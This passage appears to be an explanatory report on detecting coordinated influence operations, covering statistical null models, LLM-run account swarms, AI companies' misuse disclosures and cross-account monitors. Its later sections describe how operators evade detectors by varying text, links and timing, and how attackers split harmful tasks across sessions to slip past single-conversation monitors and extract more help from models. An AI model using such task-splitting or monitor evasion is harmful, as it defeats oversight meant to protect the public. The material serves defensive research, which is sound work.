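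### Edges inferred from behaviour

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* gives one way to calculate the edges. For a single kind of activity, such as using hashtags, the weight of the edge between two accounts is

weight = sum over shared items of e^(−β × time gap) ÷ (number of accounts that used the item − 1)

The constant β sets how quickly a shared action loses value as the time between the two accounts' actions grows. Suppose the value halves every ten minutes. Two accounts that use a hashtag ten minutes apart then add 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125 to the weight of the edge between them if five accounts used it in total, but only 0.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005 if 1,001 did. Accounts that keep sharing rare items within minutes of each other build up a heavy edge, and the analyst then looks for groups of accounts joined by heavy edges.

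Researchers don't agree on how close in time two actions must be to suggest coordination. Some methods count only retweets within 10 seconds of each other, while others allow minutes or hours. Comparison with ordinary users can also overturn a finding of coordination. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* cites a 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues, who added ordinary accounts to the data and found no statistical evidence of the coordination between states that earlier studies had suggested.

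### Testing a pair of accounts

In that paper, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä start from a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. They test every pair of accounts that acted on at least one item in common:

1. Take one shared item and measure the average gap between an action by one account and the next action by the other.
2. Redraw the times of the actions 100 times according to the null model, and count how often the average gap is as short as the real one or shorter.
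3. Add one to the count and divide by 101. The result is a p-value, roughly the probability that chance alone would bring the two accounts this close together.
4. Combine the p-values for all the items that the pair shared into a single p-value, p.
5. Give the pair the score −ln p − 1.

A pair with a p-value of 0.05 scores about 2.0, and one with a p-value of 0.5 scores about −0.3. If the accounts act independently and the null model is right, the scores average zero.

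The result depends on what the analyst counts as chance, so the researchers compared four null models. All of them keep the record of which account acted on which item and change only the times:

- The uniform-modality model spreads actions evenly over the whole period in which that kind of activity took place.
- The uniform-account model spreads each account's actions evenly over the period in which that account was active.
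- The account-activity model keeps the date of each action and redraws the hour from the account's usual habits on that day of the week.
- The item-virality model redraws the times from the moments when any account acted on the item, so it allows for everyone rushing to share the same news.

Two night-shift nurses who both post at 4 a.m. might look synchronised under the uniform models but not under the account-activity model. Two football fans who share the same clip of a goal within a minute of each other could look synchronised under every model except item-virality. None of the four models accounts for both personal habits and popular items.

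### How strong the signal must be

The pair scores fill a square table with one row and one column for each account. If some of the accounts are coordinating, the scores where their rows and columns cross will be higher on average. Statisticians call this group of higher scores a planted block. The analyst doesn't know which rows belong to the block and has to find it among scores that vary at random.

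The signal strength, written μ, is the average score of the pairs inside the block. The paper divides the possibilities into three regimes:

- Detection is impossible if μ is so low that no test can reliably tell whether a block exists, however much computing power it uses. For any test, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of a miss add up to at least 0.34.
- Detection is hard if μ is above that level but the efficient tests in the paper still fail.
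- Detection is easy if an efficient test works.

Take 100 coordinating accounts among 10,000. With n for all the accounts and k for the coordinating ones, the thresholds are

lower threshold = √(2 ln(n/k) ÷ (k − 1)) = √(2 × ln 100 ÷ 99) ≈ 0.31

upper threshold = √n ÷ (k − 1) = 100 ÷ 99 ≈ 1.01

Under the paper's assumptions, a signal of 0.31 means that about 10% of the group's pairs have a p-value below 0.05, compared with 5% by chance. At 1.01, the share is about 23%. The group has 4,950 pairs, while the whole table has about 50 million, of which 2.5 million would fall below 0.05 by chance, so a list of the most suspicious pairs would not reveal the group. The group can still be detected because its extra low p-values all involve the same 100 accounts.

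The upper threshold comes from a test based on the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest overall pattern in the table. Random scores alone produce a value of about 2√n, or 200 here. The block adds a pattern of strength 99 × μ, and this raises the largest eigenvalue above 200 only when 99 × μ exceeds √n, or 100.

Between the thresholds, an analyst could in principle check every group of 100 accounts, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ of them. This search is known to work only above about 0.43. Nobody has proved whether any test works between 0.31 and 0.43.

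The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the group and of the population. The same paper gives different formulas for large groups, for which simply adding up all the scores is the better efficient test. Applying whichever formula fits gives:

| Accounts searched | Coordinating accounts | No test is reliable below | An efficient test works above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
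| 10,000 | 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The last row matters most to a defender. If other evidence, such as registration records, narrows the search from 10,000 accounts to 1,000 without excluding any of the group's accounts, a signal of 0.2 that was impossible to detect becomes easy to detect.

Combining several kinds of activity also makes coordination easier to detect. Adding a pair's scores from M independent, equally informative kinds multiplies the signal by M but the random variation by only √M, so both thresholds fall by a factor of √M. With four kinds, the thresholds halve to about 0.15 and 0.51. A group with a signal of 0.6 in each of hashtags, links, replies and reposts would therefore be easy to detect from all four together, even though it would be hard to detect from any one.

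The formulas behind these figures are approximations for large populations. They assume that the pair scores are independent, that the group is equally coordinated throughout and that every pair has shared at least one item. Real accounts violate all three assumptions, so the thresholds are more useful as a guide to which factors matter than as a rule for a platform to apply.

### Results on 26 known operations

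The researchers then measured the signal in 26 information operations on Twitter whose accounts were already labelled. In each operation, they treated seven kinds of activity as separate layers: hashtags, links, mentions, replies to a post, replies to an account, reposts of a post and reposts of an account.

They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation) with recall (the share of the operation's accounts that the method flags):

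F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is 1 for a perfect result and 0 if the method finds none of the accounts. The next table gives the results for the eigenvalue method, with the median F1 taken over all operations and single kinds of activity:

| Null model | Layers in the easy regime | Average signal of the labelled pairs | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 3.43 | 0.36 |
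| Uniform-account | 81% | 2.57 | 0.40 |
| Account-activity | 54% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Item-virality | 36% | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The same operations can look easy or impossible to detect, depending on what the analyst attributes to chance. With a stricter null model, analysts wrongly suspect fewer ordinary users but also dismiss some real coordination as chance.

The item-virality model performed poorly, finding no signal in half of the layers, partly because the datasets include only a sample of ordinary users. As a result, many items appear to have been shared by exactly two accounts. Redrawing the times from only two share times produces either the real gap or a gap of zero, so the real gap can never look unusually short. A platform that can see everyone who shared an item would not have this problem.

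The regimes predicted where detection would work. The median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48 in the easy layers, depending on the null model, and never above 0.04 in the hard and impossible layers.

The highest median F1 for any single kind of activity was 0.62, for reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model. For an operation of 100 accounts, an F1 of 0.62 could mean that the method flags 100 accounts, of which 62 belong to the operation and 38 to uninvolved people. The best of 20 earlier methods had a median of 0.39 on the same operations. The comparison is not exact, because the new method was given the size of the group in advance, while each earlier method was scored on whichever of its groups best matched the operation. An analyst looking for an unknown operation would not know its size or which group matched it best.

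### Why a dense group proves little

An analyst may take a tightly connected group in a similarity network as evidence of an operation. A common check is to shuffle the edge weights and see whether the group is denser than any that appear by chance.

In this data, groups nearly always passed that check. Under the account-activity model, 51 layers were in the impossible regime. The search found a group denser than chance in 47 of them, but only 15 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would. When the researchers combined all seven kinds of activity, a median of 4% to 22% of the group's accounts belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. Pairs of accounts in these mostly innocent groups had signals 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as pairs in the actual operations.

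The check fails because it compares the group with a network that has no structure. Ordinary users also form dense groups around shared interests, languages and events, and a shuffled network contains none of these groups.

Combining layers also helped less than it should in theory. Seven independent kinds of activity should lower the thresholds by a factor of about 2.6, but the average pair had acted together in only 1.34 kinds, so there was usually little to combine. Different accounts in an operation also did different things, with some reposting and others pushing hashtags, so adding the layers diluted the strongest signal with weak ones. The combined layer was easy in 18 to 23 of the 26 operations, all of which were already easy in at least one kind of activity alone.

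Combining layers still helps, because an analyst may not know in advance which activity an operation will use. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* reports tests on 32 operations, in which a method that looks for accounts retweeting the same posts had an F1 of at least 0.98 on three and zero on nine.

### Labels from operations that were caught

The simplest null models recovered the operations best, even though they are the least realistic. This suggests that the accounts in the benchmark did little to imitate the timing of ordinary users. The platform labelled only the operations it caught, so the data may be missing those that hid better. If so, a detector's score on the benchmark measures how well it finds careless operations, and its detection rate across all operations could be much lower.

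The sampling of ordinary accounts also makes detection look easier. The datasets cover these accounts only on dates when they used an operation's hashtags, with at most 100 posts each, while the operation's accounts may have records spanning years. The uniform-account model spreads each account's actions over its own recorded period. Ten minutes is about 1/144 of a day but only about 1/105,000 of two years, so under this model, two posts ten minutes apart are far less likely for a pair with two years of records than for a pair with one day. This difference in record length may explain some of the best-performing model's apparent skill.

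### Whether AI removes the similarity

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, later published in Science) that these signals will weaken. They describe swarms of AI-controlled accounts that have persistent identities, pursue a shared goal and vary their tone and content. Coordination detectors look for accounts too similar to be independent, so accounts that differ in slang and posting rhythm could avoid the synchrony that older detectors flag. An operator could also train a swarm to imitate the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement.

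The article argues this but does not test it. It recommends that platforms make attacks more expensive by continuously scanning for unusual coordination, and does not conclude that detection is hopeless.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It added invented campaigns to about 1.07 million real messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. For each channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real one, plus either one or four posts a day that pushed a fictional story. Because the researchers created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels belonged to them.

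They measured how well five detectors ranked campaign channels above real ones, using AUC (0.5 is no better than chance):

| What the detector compares | AUC when it works | AUC when it fails or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 if the channels copy one text | 0.36–0.53 if each rewords it |
| Shared links | 1.00 if the posts carry the same link | No useful information without one |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 if posts appear within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 if they are spread over six hours |
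| Overlapping words | 0.86–0.93 for reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague stories |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day |

This supports what Schroeder and colleagues say about the older detectors. Antonakaki and Ioannidis write that an operator can remove the first three signals without giving anything up. That is true of writing the posts, but removing a signal can sometimes defeat the campaign's purpose. A campaign to bring visitors to a website needs to include its link, and a campaign to make a hashtag trend needs many posts at once, just as a campaign to raise a product's rating has to change the rating.

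Similarity in meaning was much harder to avoid, because a campaign meant to spread one message to many people has to keep repeating it in some form. The detector turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for pairs of channels whose posts have similar numbers. It found every campaign with four posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

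At one post a day, the AUC was still high, at 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. Real channels ranked above the campaign's because they were even more alike. To hide this way, the campaign published only a quarter as many campaign posts, which may not matter to an operator with plenty of channels and time.

The tests could understate or overstate how well detection would work in practice. The campaign channels had only two weeks of history, and a platform could also have checked their registration and devices. The researchers tested each detector separately, so a combination might do better. However, their campaigns did not respond to being detected, but a real operator might.

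Evidence from an actual AI-run network is more encouraging for defenders. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* includes the 1,140 bots mentioned earlier, which used ChatGPT to write posts that promoted cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content. These are the F1 scores of four methods on the botnet and on the 32 information operations:

| Method | ChatGPT botnet | Average over 32 operations |
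|---|---|---|
| Retweets of the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Synchronised activity | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Changes in each account's behaviour over time | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The bots' AI-written text varied, but they retweeted the same posts and were active at different hours from the human accounts. These scores come from samples in which half the accounts were fake, and the last method also needs training on labelled accounts from the same campaign. Every network in these datasets, including the botnet, had already been caught.

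Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* that AI agents may behave alike without instructions to coordinate. They simulated a social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary ones, all controlled by language models. Even when the campaign agents didn't know who their teammates were, the average similarity of their posts was 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical meaning, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary agents. The campaign agents were also more than twice as similar as the ordinary agents in what they re-shared. Telling them who their teammates were increased both kinds of similarity.

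This is weaker evidence against Schroeder and colleagues than it seems. The campaign agents all had instructions to promote the same candidate and hashtag, and nobody had asked them to avoid looking coordinated. Half of the ordinary agents supported the other side, so the campaign agents were bound to be more alike than the ordinary ones.

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), some of whom co-wrote the Science article, have since built a simulator for such campaigns. *IO Factory* describes runs with up to 100,000 agents, but its main measure is how far a campaign shifts the beliefs of a simulated audience. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still lists making swarms testable as a central priority, and suggests measuring how swarm-like a campaign is instead of classifying it as a swarm or not.

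The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the Science article. AI makes it easy to evade detectors that look for copied text, shared links or simultaneous posts, if the operator varies all three. A campaign that repeats one message often is still easy to find by its meaning, at least when people write most of the surrounding posts.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. All five detectors failed there. The typical ordinary channel's score for similarity in meaning was about 40 times higher than in the real data, so the campaign no longer stood out. The simulation exaggerates the problem because one model wrote everything in response to the same news, but honest users who write with AI could also make posts on real platforms more alike.

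### Coordination among AI agents

Moltbook is a social platform for AI agents, which post, comment and vote in topic-based communities. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) records 30 days of activity on the platform in January and February 2026, covering 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. It defines a coordination episode as at least five agents commenting or voting on the same item within ten minutes.

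Researchers found 5,479 episodes of coordinated engagement with posts, which on average involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes. These posts received 506% more comments and votes in their first five days than similar posts without coordinated engagement, and appeared in the platform's feeds 243% more often.

A null model would have been useful here. The most discussed post on Moltbook drew comments from 895 agents, and a post that popular will probably get five within ten minutes without any coordination. Some of the 506% difference in activity also comes from the definition itself, which selects posts that had a burst of activity. Mukherjee and colleagues describe their figures as associations and don't claim that coordination caused the difference. They also warn that their labels, which rely partly on the platform's own spam marks, are not ground truth.

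Ordinary signs of common control can also mislead on such a platform. One X account was linked to 2,328 of the agents, but it belonged to Moltbook's creator, who used them for maintenance and testing. When the researchers excluded accounts known to be linked to the platform itself, the number of coordinated posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375, and the increase in early engagement fell from 506% to 365%.

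AI agents may also act together more readily than people do. After one very active agent commented, other agents that followed up on the same post did so within a minute on average. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites studies in which interacting AI agents developed shared conventions without being told to. A null model based on human habits would probably classify much of this as coordination, so a monitor for AI agents would need to measure how independent agents normally behave.

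### Fans, activists and news channels

Even a perfect null model can only rule out chance. Suppose 200 fans agree in a group chat to post a hashtag at eight o'clock on a singer's birthday. Their p-values will correctly be tiny, because they are coordinating. But no hidden operator controls them, and most platforms would have no reason to remove them. Activists who organise a day of protest posts produce the same pattern.

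Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that malicious AI coordination is hard to distinguish from grassroots campaigns, which also come in bursts. Mukherjee and colleagues treat coordination as a sign of risk that calls for human review, not as proof of intent. This distinction matters more when hidden operations are rarer. If a platform had 1,000 honest groups that coordinate and 10 hidden operations, a detector could flag every coordinated group without statistical error, and 99% of the flagged groups would still be honest.

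The item-virality model removes one source of confusion by accounting for people who react to popular news at the same time. It doesn't help with the fans, who planned their posts. Telling them apart from an operation requires evidence about who controls the accounts, such as shared devices, payments or registration details. An AI company that groups conversations by similarity has the same difficulty with customers who happen to want the same thing.

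Mistakes of this kind do not fall evenly. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in a campaign. For campaigns with four posts a day, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. For the hardest campaign, with one post a day in each channel's own voice, it flagged 16.6%:

| Type of real channel | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
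| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The channels most at risk were those that relay the same agencies or echo each other. Which communities are affected also depends on the detector. The detector that compares words flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, although there were only eight. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns could unintentionally remove mainly one side of a political argument, so the researchers recommend reporting errors separately for each community.

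A detector can also mistake people whom a campaign has persuaded for members of it. In the simulated Telegram, 15 ordinary channels began to repeat one campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged 11 of them as members. It flagged just over half of all ordinary channels in that simulation, so it flagged the persuaded ones somewhat more often than the rest. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that telling persuaded channels apart from the campaign would require other evidence, such as an account's history and who influenced whom.

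## How AI companies have found networks of misusing accounts

An operator who uses a commercial AI model to write posts leaves records with both the company that runs the model and the platform that carries the posts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have banned accounts that supported covert campaigns, and they publish some of the cases.

### What an AI company can see

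An AI company has its customers' prompts, the model's replies, registration details, payment records, internet addresses and times of use. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can sometimes stop an operation before it publishes anything, because people use Claude to plan campaigns and choose targets as well as to write. But the company cannot follow an operation once it goes live, so its investigators have to search public posts or rely on other people's data to learn where the text went and who responded.

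A social platform can see which accounts posted a text, who follows them, who replied and which devices those accounts used, but it can't see the instructions that produced the text, which the AI company has.

Apart from colleagues who share a business workspace, an AI company's customers also don't befriend, follow or reply to one another. The company therefore has to infer an interaction graph from traces such as a shared payment card, a shared internet address, similar prompts or simultaneous activity. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Colleagues may share an address and a company card, and students on one course may paste in the same assignment. An operator can weaken the inferred links by changing how its accounts pay, connect or write, but it can't link them to strangers' accounts by sending friend requests, as it could on a social network.

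In some operations, the AI company has no network of its own accounts to find, because a single account can supply hundreds of others elsewhere. Anthropic gives these examples:

| Operation | Claude accounts | Outside Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency selling political influence | 1 | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 X accounts that posted comments |
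| A Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | 1 | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site |
| A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed by the United Arab Emirates | 1 | About 300 social media accounts |

In the French case, the evidence that connected the news sites came from outside Claude. The agency registered their addresses over ten weeks and ran them all on the same infrastructure. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the content it found drew little visible response from real readers.

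An operator in Bangladesh did the reverse and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to publish fake news for one political party. A program sent the requests, each for 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic lists this output format among the operation's identifying marks, but does not say whether it used the format to connect the 29 accounts.

Another operation, which supported an exiled Iranian opposition group, had no shared account infrastructure and no visible signs of coordination, but its members used the same AI agent and followed the same playbook in every workspace. Anthropic linked the activity to the group and found that at least four participants worked for the group's official media. The case suggests that investigators can use the content of users' requests to connect accounts whose records show no link.

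### OpenAI's influence-operation cases

OpenAI described seven operations in three reports between February and August 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. OpenAI rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category 6. Category 4 means mainstream media have picked up the content.

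| Operation | ChatGPT accounts banned | How the investigation began | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Several, probably in five countries | Not disclosed | Low Category 4 |
| No Bell | 1 | A lead from Meta | Low Category 4 |
| Fish Food | Several | Not disclosed | High Category 3 |
| China's "cyber special operations" | 1 | Not disclosed | Not rated |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Several | Not disclosed | No meaningful breakout found |
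| Tech and Tariffs | Several | Not disclosed | Category 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Several | AI-generated social media posts | Low Category 3 |

In the Trolling Stone operation, users in different countries wrote Spanish-language posts defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some ChatGPT accounts generated articles, and others generated the comments that appeared under them. A user in Pakistan also pasted into ChatGPT instructions for running the operation, including a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account. The Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites in Argentina seem to have published some of the articles.

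No Bell was a single user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles about African politics. News sites in Africa published them, many under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, who does not appear to exist. Other text from the same user appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as local news outlets, and Meta banned those Pages.

Fish Food shows how an AI company's records can link accounts on another platform. A user connected with Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account with no declared connection to Rybar. The tweets were worded differently, and only OpenAI could see that they came from the same request. Changing whom the accounts follow would not remove that link. But OpenAI couldn't establish how the text reached the accounts, so the link doesn't prove that one operator ran all six.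 The tweets' views ranged from 57 to over 150,000, probably because the least viewed came from an account with 827 followers and the most viewed from one with more than 600,000.

The Chinese case also started from one account, whose user had ties to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched for a rare hashtag mentioned in the report and found a small number of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, many from accounts created in late October.

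Other status reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts got more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of the user's claims, partly because only the social platforms had the evidence.

The two operations in the June report also came from China. In Data Center Bandwagon, users posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity prices. They asked ChatGPT to edit a work report about Facebook that discussed keeping the accounts' activity separate so that the platform would not detect coordination. So at least some operators think about the links between their accounts, although this team revealed its plan to OpenAI by asking for help with the report.

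Of these cases, OpenAI came closest to using an interaction graph in Tech and Tariffs. People used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American trade policy, and a group of fake-looking X accounts published them. A second group of X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI's models did not seem to have written any of the second group's posts, so OpenAI could not connect the two groups from its own records. It connected them because the second group reposted the first group's content, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted the tweet looked fake and were created in late 2025, and X seems to have suspended them without OpenAI's help.

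An operator can easily avoid these links. If the two groups had never amplified each other or quoted the same tweet, OpenAI would have had much less reason to treat them as one network.

The August case began with social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. The posts came from ChatGPT users who were very probably in Russia, and appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One user also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity, which connected the channels to the campaign. The channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, while the institute's own accounts had few. Some real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine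 how they were related to the users in Russia.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two further cases in October. In one, a Russian group had set up a research centre in Latin America whose local employees seem not to have known who they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). This was the first operation OpenAI had rated Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see the group using ChatGPT to write campaign material. The group mainly used it to write reports for a superior, so a monitor that looked only for propaganda could have missed these accounts.

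The second operation, from Iran, placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under false names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found planting stories in established media seemed to reach more people than using fake social media accounts. An operation like this needs few social media accounts, so detectors that look for links between them have few links to find.

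### Thousands of accounts used to copy a model

The largest account networks that AI companies have disclosed were used for distillation, not for influencing the public. Distillation means training one AI model on the output of a stronger one. It is a normal technique, but Anthropic bans outsiders from using Claude for it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax made more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

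A single request could look harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaign became visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic used internet addresses, infrastructure and the technical data attached to requests to identify the companies behind the campaigns and, in DeepSeek's case, individual researchers. Moonshot used several types of account, and Anthropic reports that this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as coordinated, but doesn't say how much harder.

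The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Shared infrastructure could therefore show that accounts belonged to the same reseller, but not that the people using them were working together.

Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

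Traffic per account varied widely between networks. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 each. In a separate case, Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, no more than an ordinary customer might send. A limit on each account's usage could have caught Alibaba's network but probably not Moonshot's.

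A fraud case shows the same problem with relying on content. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. In two weeks, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that it could not see the deception or how the studio made money in any single exchange.

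### What the companies leave out

The published cases are only some of the operations that the companies caught. Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Many of the operators were also careless. Users in three Iranian operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's internet address, but repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs. More careful operators may be missing from the published cases, as they may be from the labelled Twitter operations.

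The companies say little about their methods. Anthropic mentions classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools for finding coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, without explaining how they work. It often credits only "internal investigations" or "internal detections". Researchers have published experimental monitors that combine evidence across accounts, but the companies' reports don't show how similar their own systems are.

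Neither error rate can be calculated from these reports. The companies don't estimate how many networks they missed or report how many innocent customers they banned. OpenAI gives the number of accounts for only two of the seven operations in the table, and in both cases the number is one.

No public case shows an operator defeating an AI company's graph classifier by changing the links between accounts. This is weak evidence that such classifiers are robust, because a company would have nothing to report if an evasion succeeded, and neither company has confirmed that it uses such a classifier. The cases do show operators trying to hide connections. For instance, the dating-app studio varied the code of its apps to defeat the similarity checks that app stores use to link related apps. Anthropic does not report whether this worked.

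### Combining the evidence from both sides

Companies can fill some of the gaps by sharing indicators, which are details that help others recognise the same operation, such as web addresses, account names or distinctive text. Companies found the No Bell operation this way. Meta had the Facebook Pages, and OpenAI had the account used to write for them.

AI companies also share leads with each other. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to its service, and Anthropic then found an account that was producing political posts for a Kenyan audience in batches of exactly 50. Other leads come from outside researchers. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, helped Anthropic expose an operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

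Anthropic published a sample of the French network's fake news sites and their matching X accounts, along with an identifier that tied the sites to one account. A platform can search for these indicators, then look for related accounts in its own records. In its distillation cases, Anthropic shared indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

Matching published text to a model's output works best when the operator posts the output unchanged. In Trolling Stone and No Bell, someone had removed the dashes from some of ChatGPT's articles but changed little else, so OpenAI could still recognise them. Heavier rewriting would make a match less certain.

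Operators can also divide the work between several AI services, so that each company sees only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that this is increasingly common. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after OpenAI had exposed it, and that used other companies' tools to make videos. When operators run a model on their own computers, as the Chinese user's reports described, no AI company has the prompts.

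Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly lists an account as part of a network, others may act on that listing, and the account's owner may not know where the mistake came from.

### Privacy and legal limits

Prompts can contain much more private information than a list of followers. When Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic received sensitive information about people who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Sharing those prompts to expose the network would also have revealed the customers' private information. Sharing web addresses and the names of public accounts carries less of this risk.

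In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to internet addresses, payment details and any prompt that identifies a person, so a company needs a legal basis to share them. The regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but only for strictly necessary data, and it gives extra protection to information about political opinions. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when certain providers may disclose the contents of customers' communications, and is less strict about account records. The Act predates chatbots, so how far it covers prompts is open to argument.

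Another question is who should decide what counts as misuse. A critic quoted by WDBO, an American radio station, objects that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Political campaigns are a difficult case because a company that bans a hidden operation may also remove opinions that many real people hold.

Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company does not store their prompts or the replies. These agreements protect confidential work, but they also prevent investigators from later comparing what different accounts asked for. Anthropic found state-linked biology researchers abusing such agreements, and argues that it needs to keep some data to identify misuse.

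## Monitors that combine evidence across AI accounts

Most published cross-account monitors target cyberattacks and other dangerous tasks, not influence campaigns. They still help show what evidence such a monitor can use and whether it depends on links between accounts the way a social network's classifier does.

### Why reading one conversation may not be enough

A standard monitor is a model that reads one conversation with an AI system and scores how suspicious it is. It can miss a harmful task split across many conversations, because each part may look harmless. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Attackers used Claude against thirty targets, and a separate program split the work into small requests that looked like routine security checks. Anthropic identified the operation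 by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Splitting a task can also get more help out of a model. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried to get nine models to help with two tasks, building a phishing kit and making an incendiary device. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the components. The success rate was 18.7% when they asked for everything in one message, 26% when they spread the requests over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used separate sessions. For two of the models, splitting the task made no meaningful difference.

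Brown and colleagues built a distributed attack to test monitors. A weaker model without effective safeguards has the overall goal and sends small pieces of the work to a stronger model, which receives only one piece at a time. On ten difficult hacking exercises, the weaker model solved none alone and 37% with this help. A standard monitor caught nearly every attack that split a task within one conversation, but only 20% of the distributed attacks.

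### How the stateful monitor works

Brown and colleagues' monitor is "stateful", which means that it keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. It handles each request as follows:

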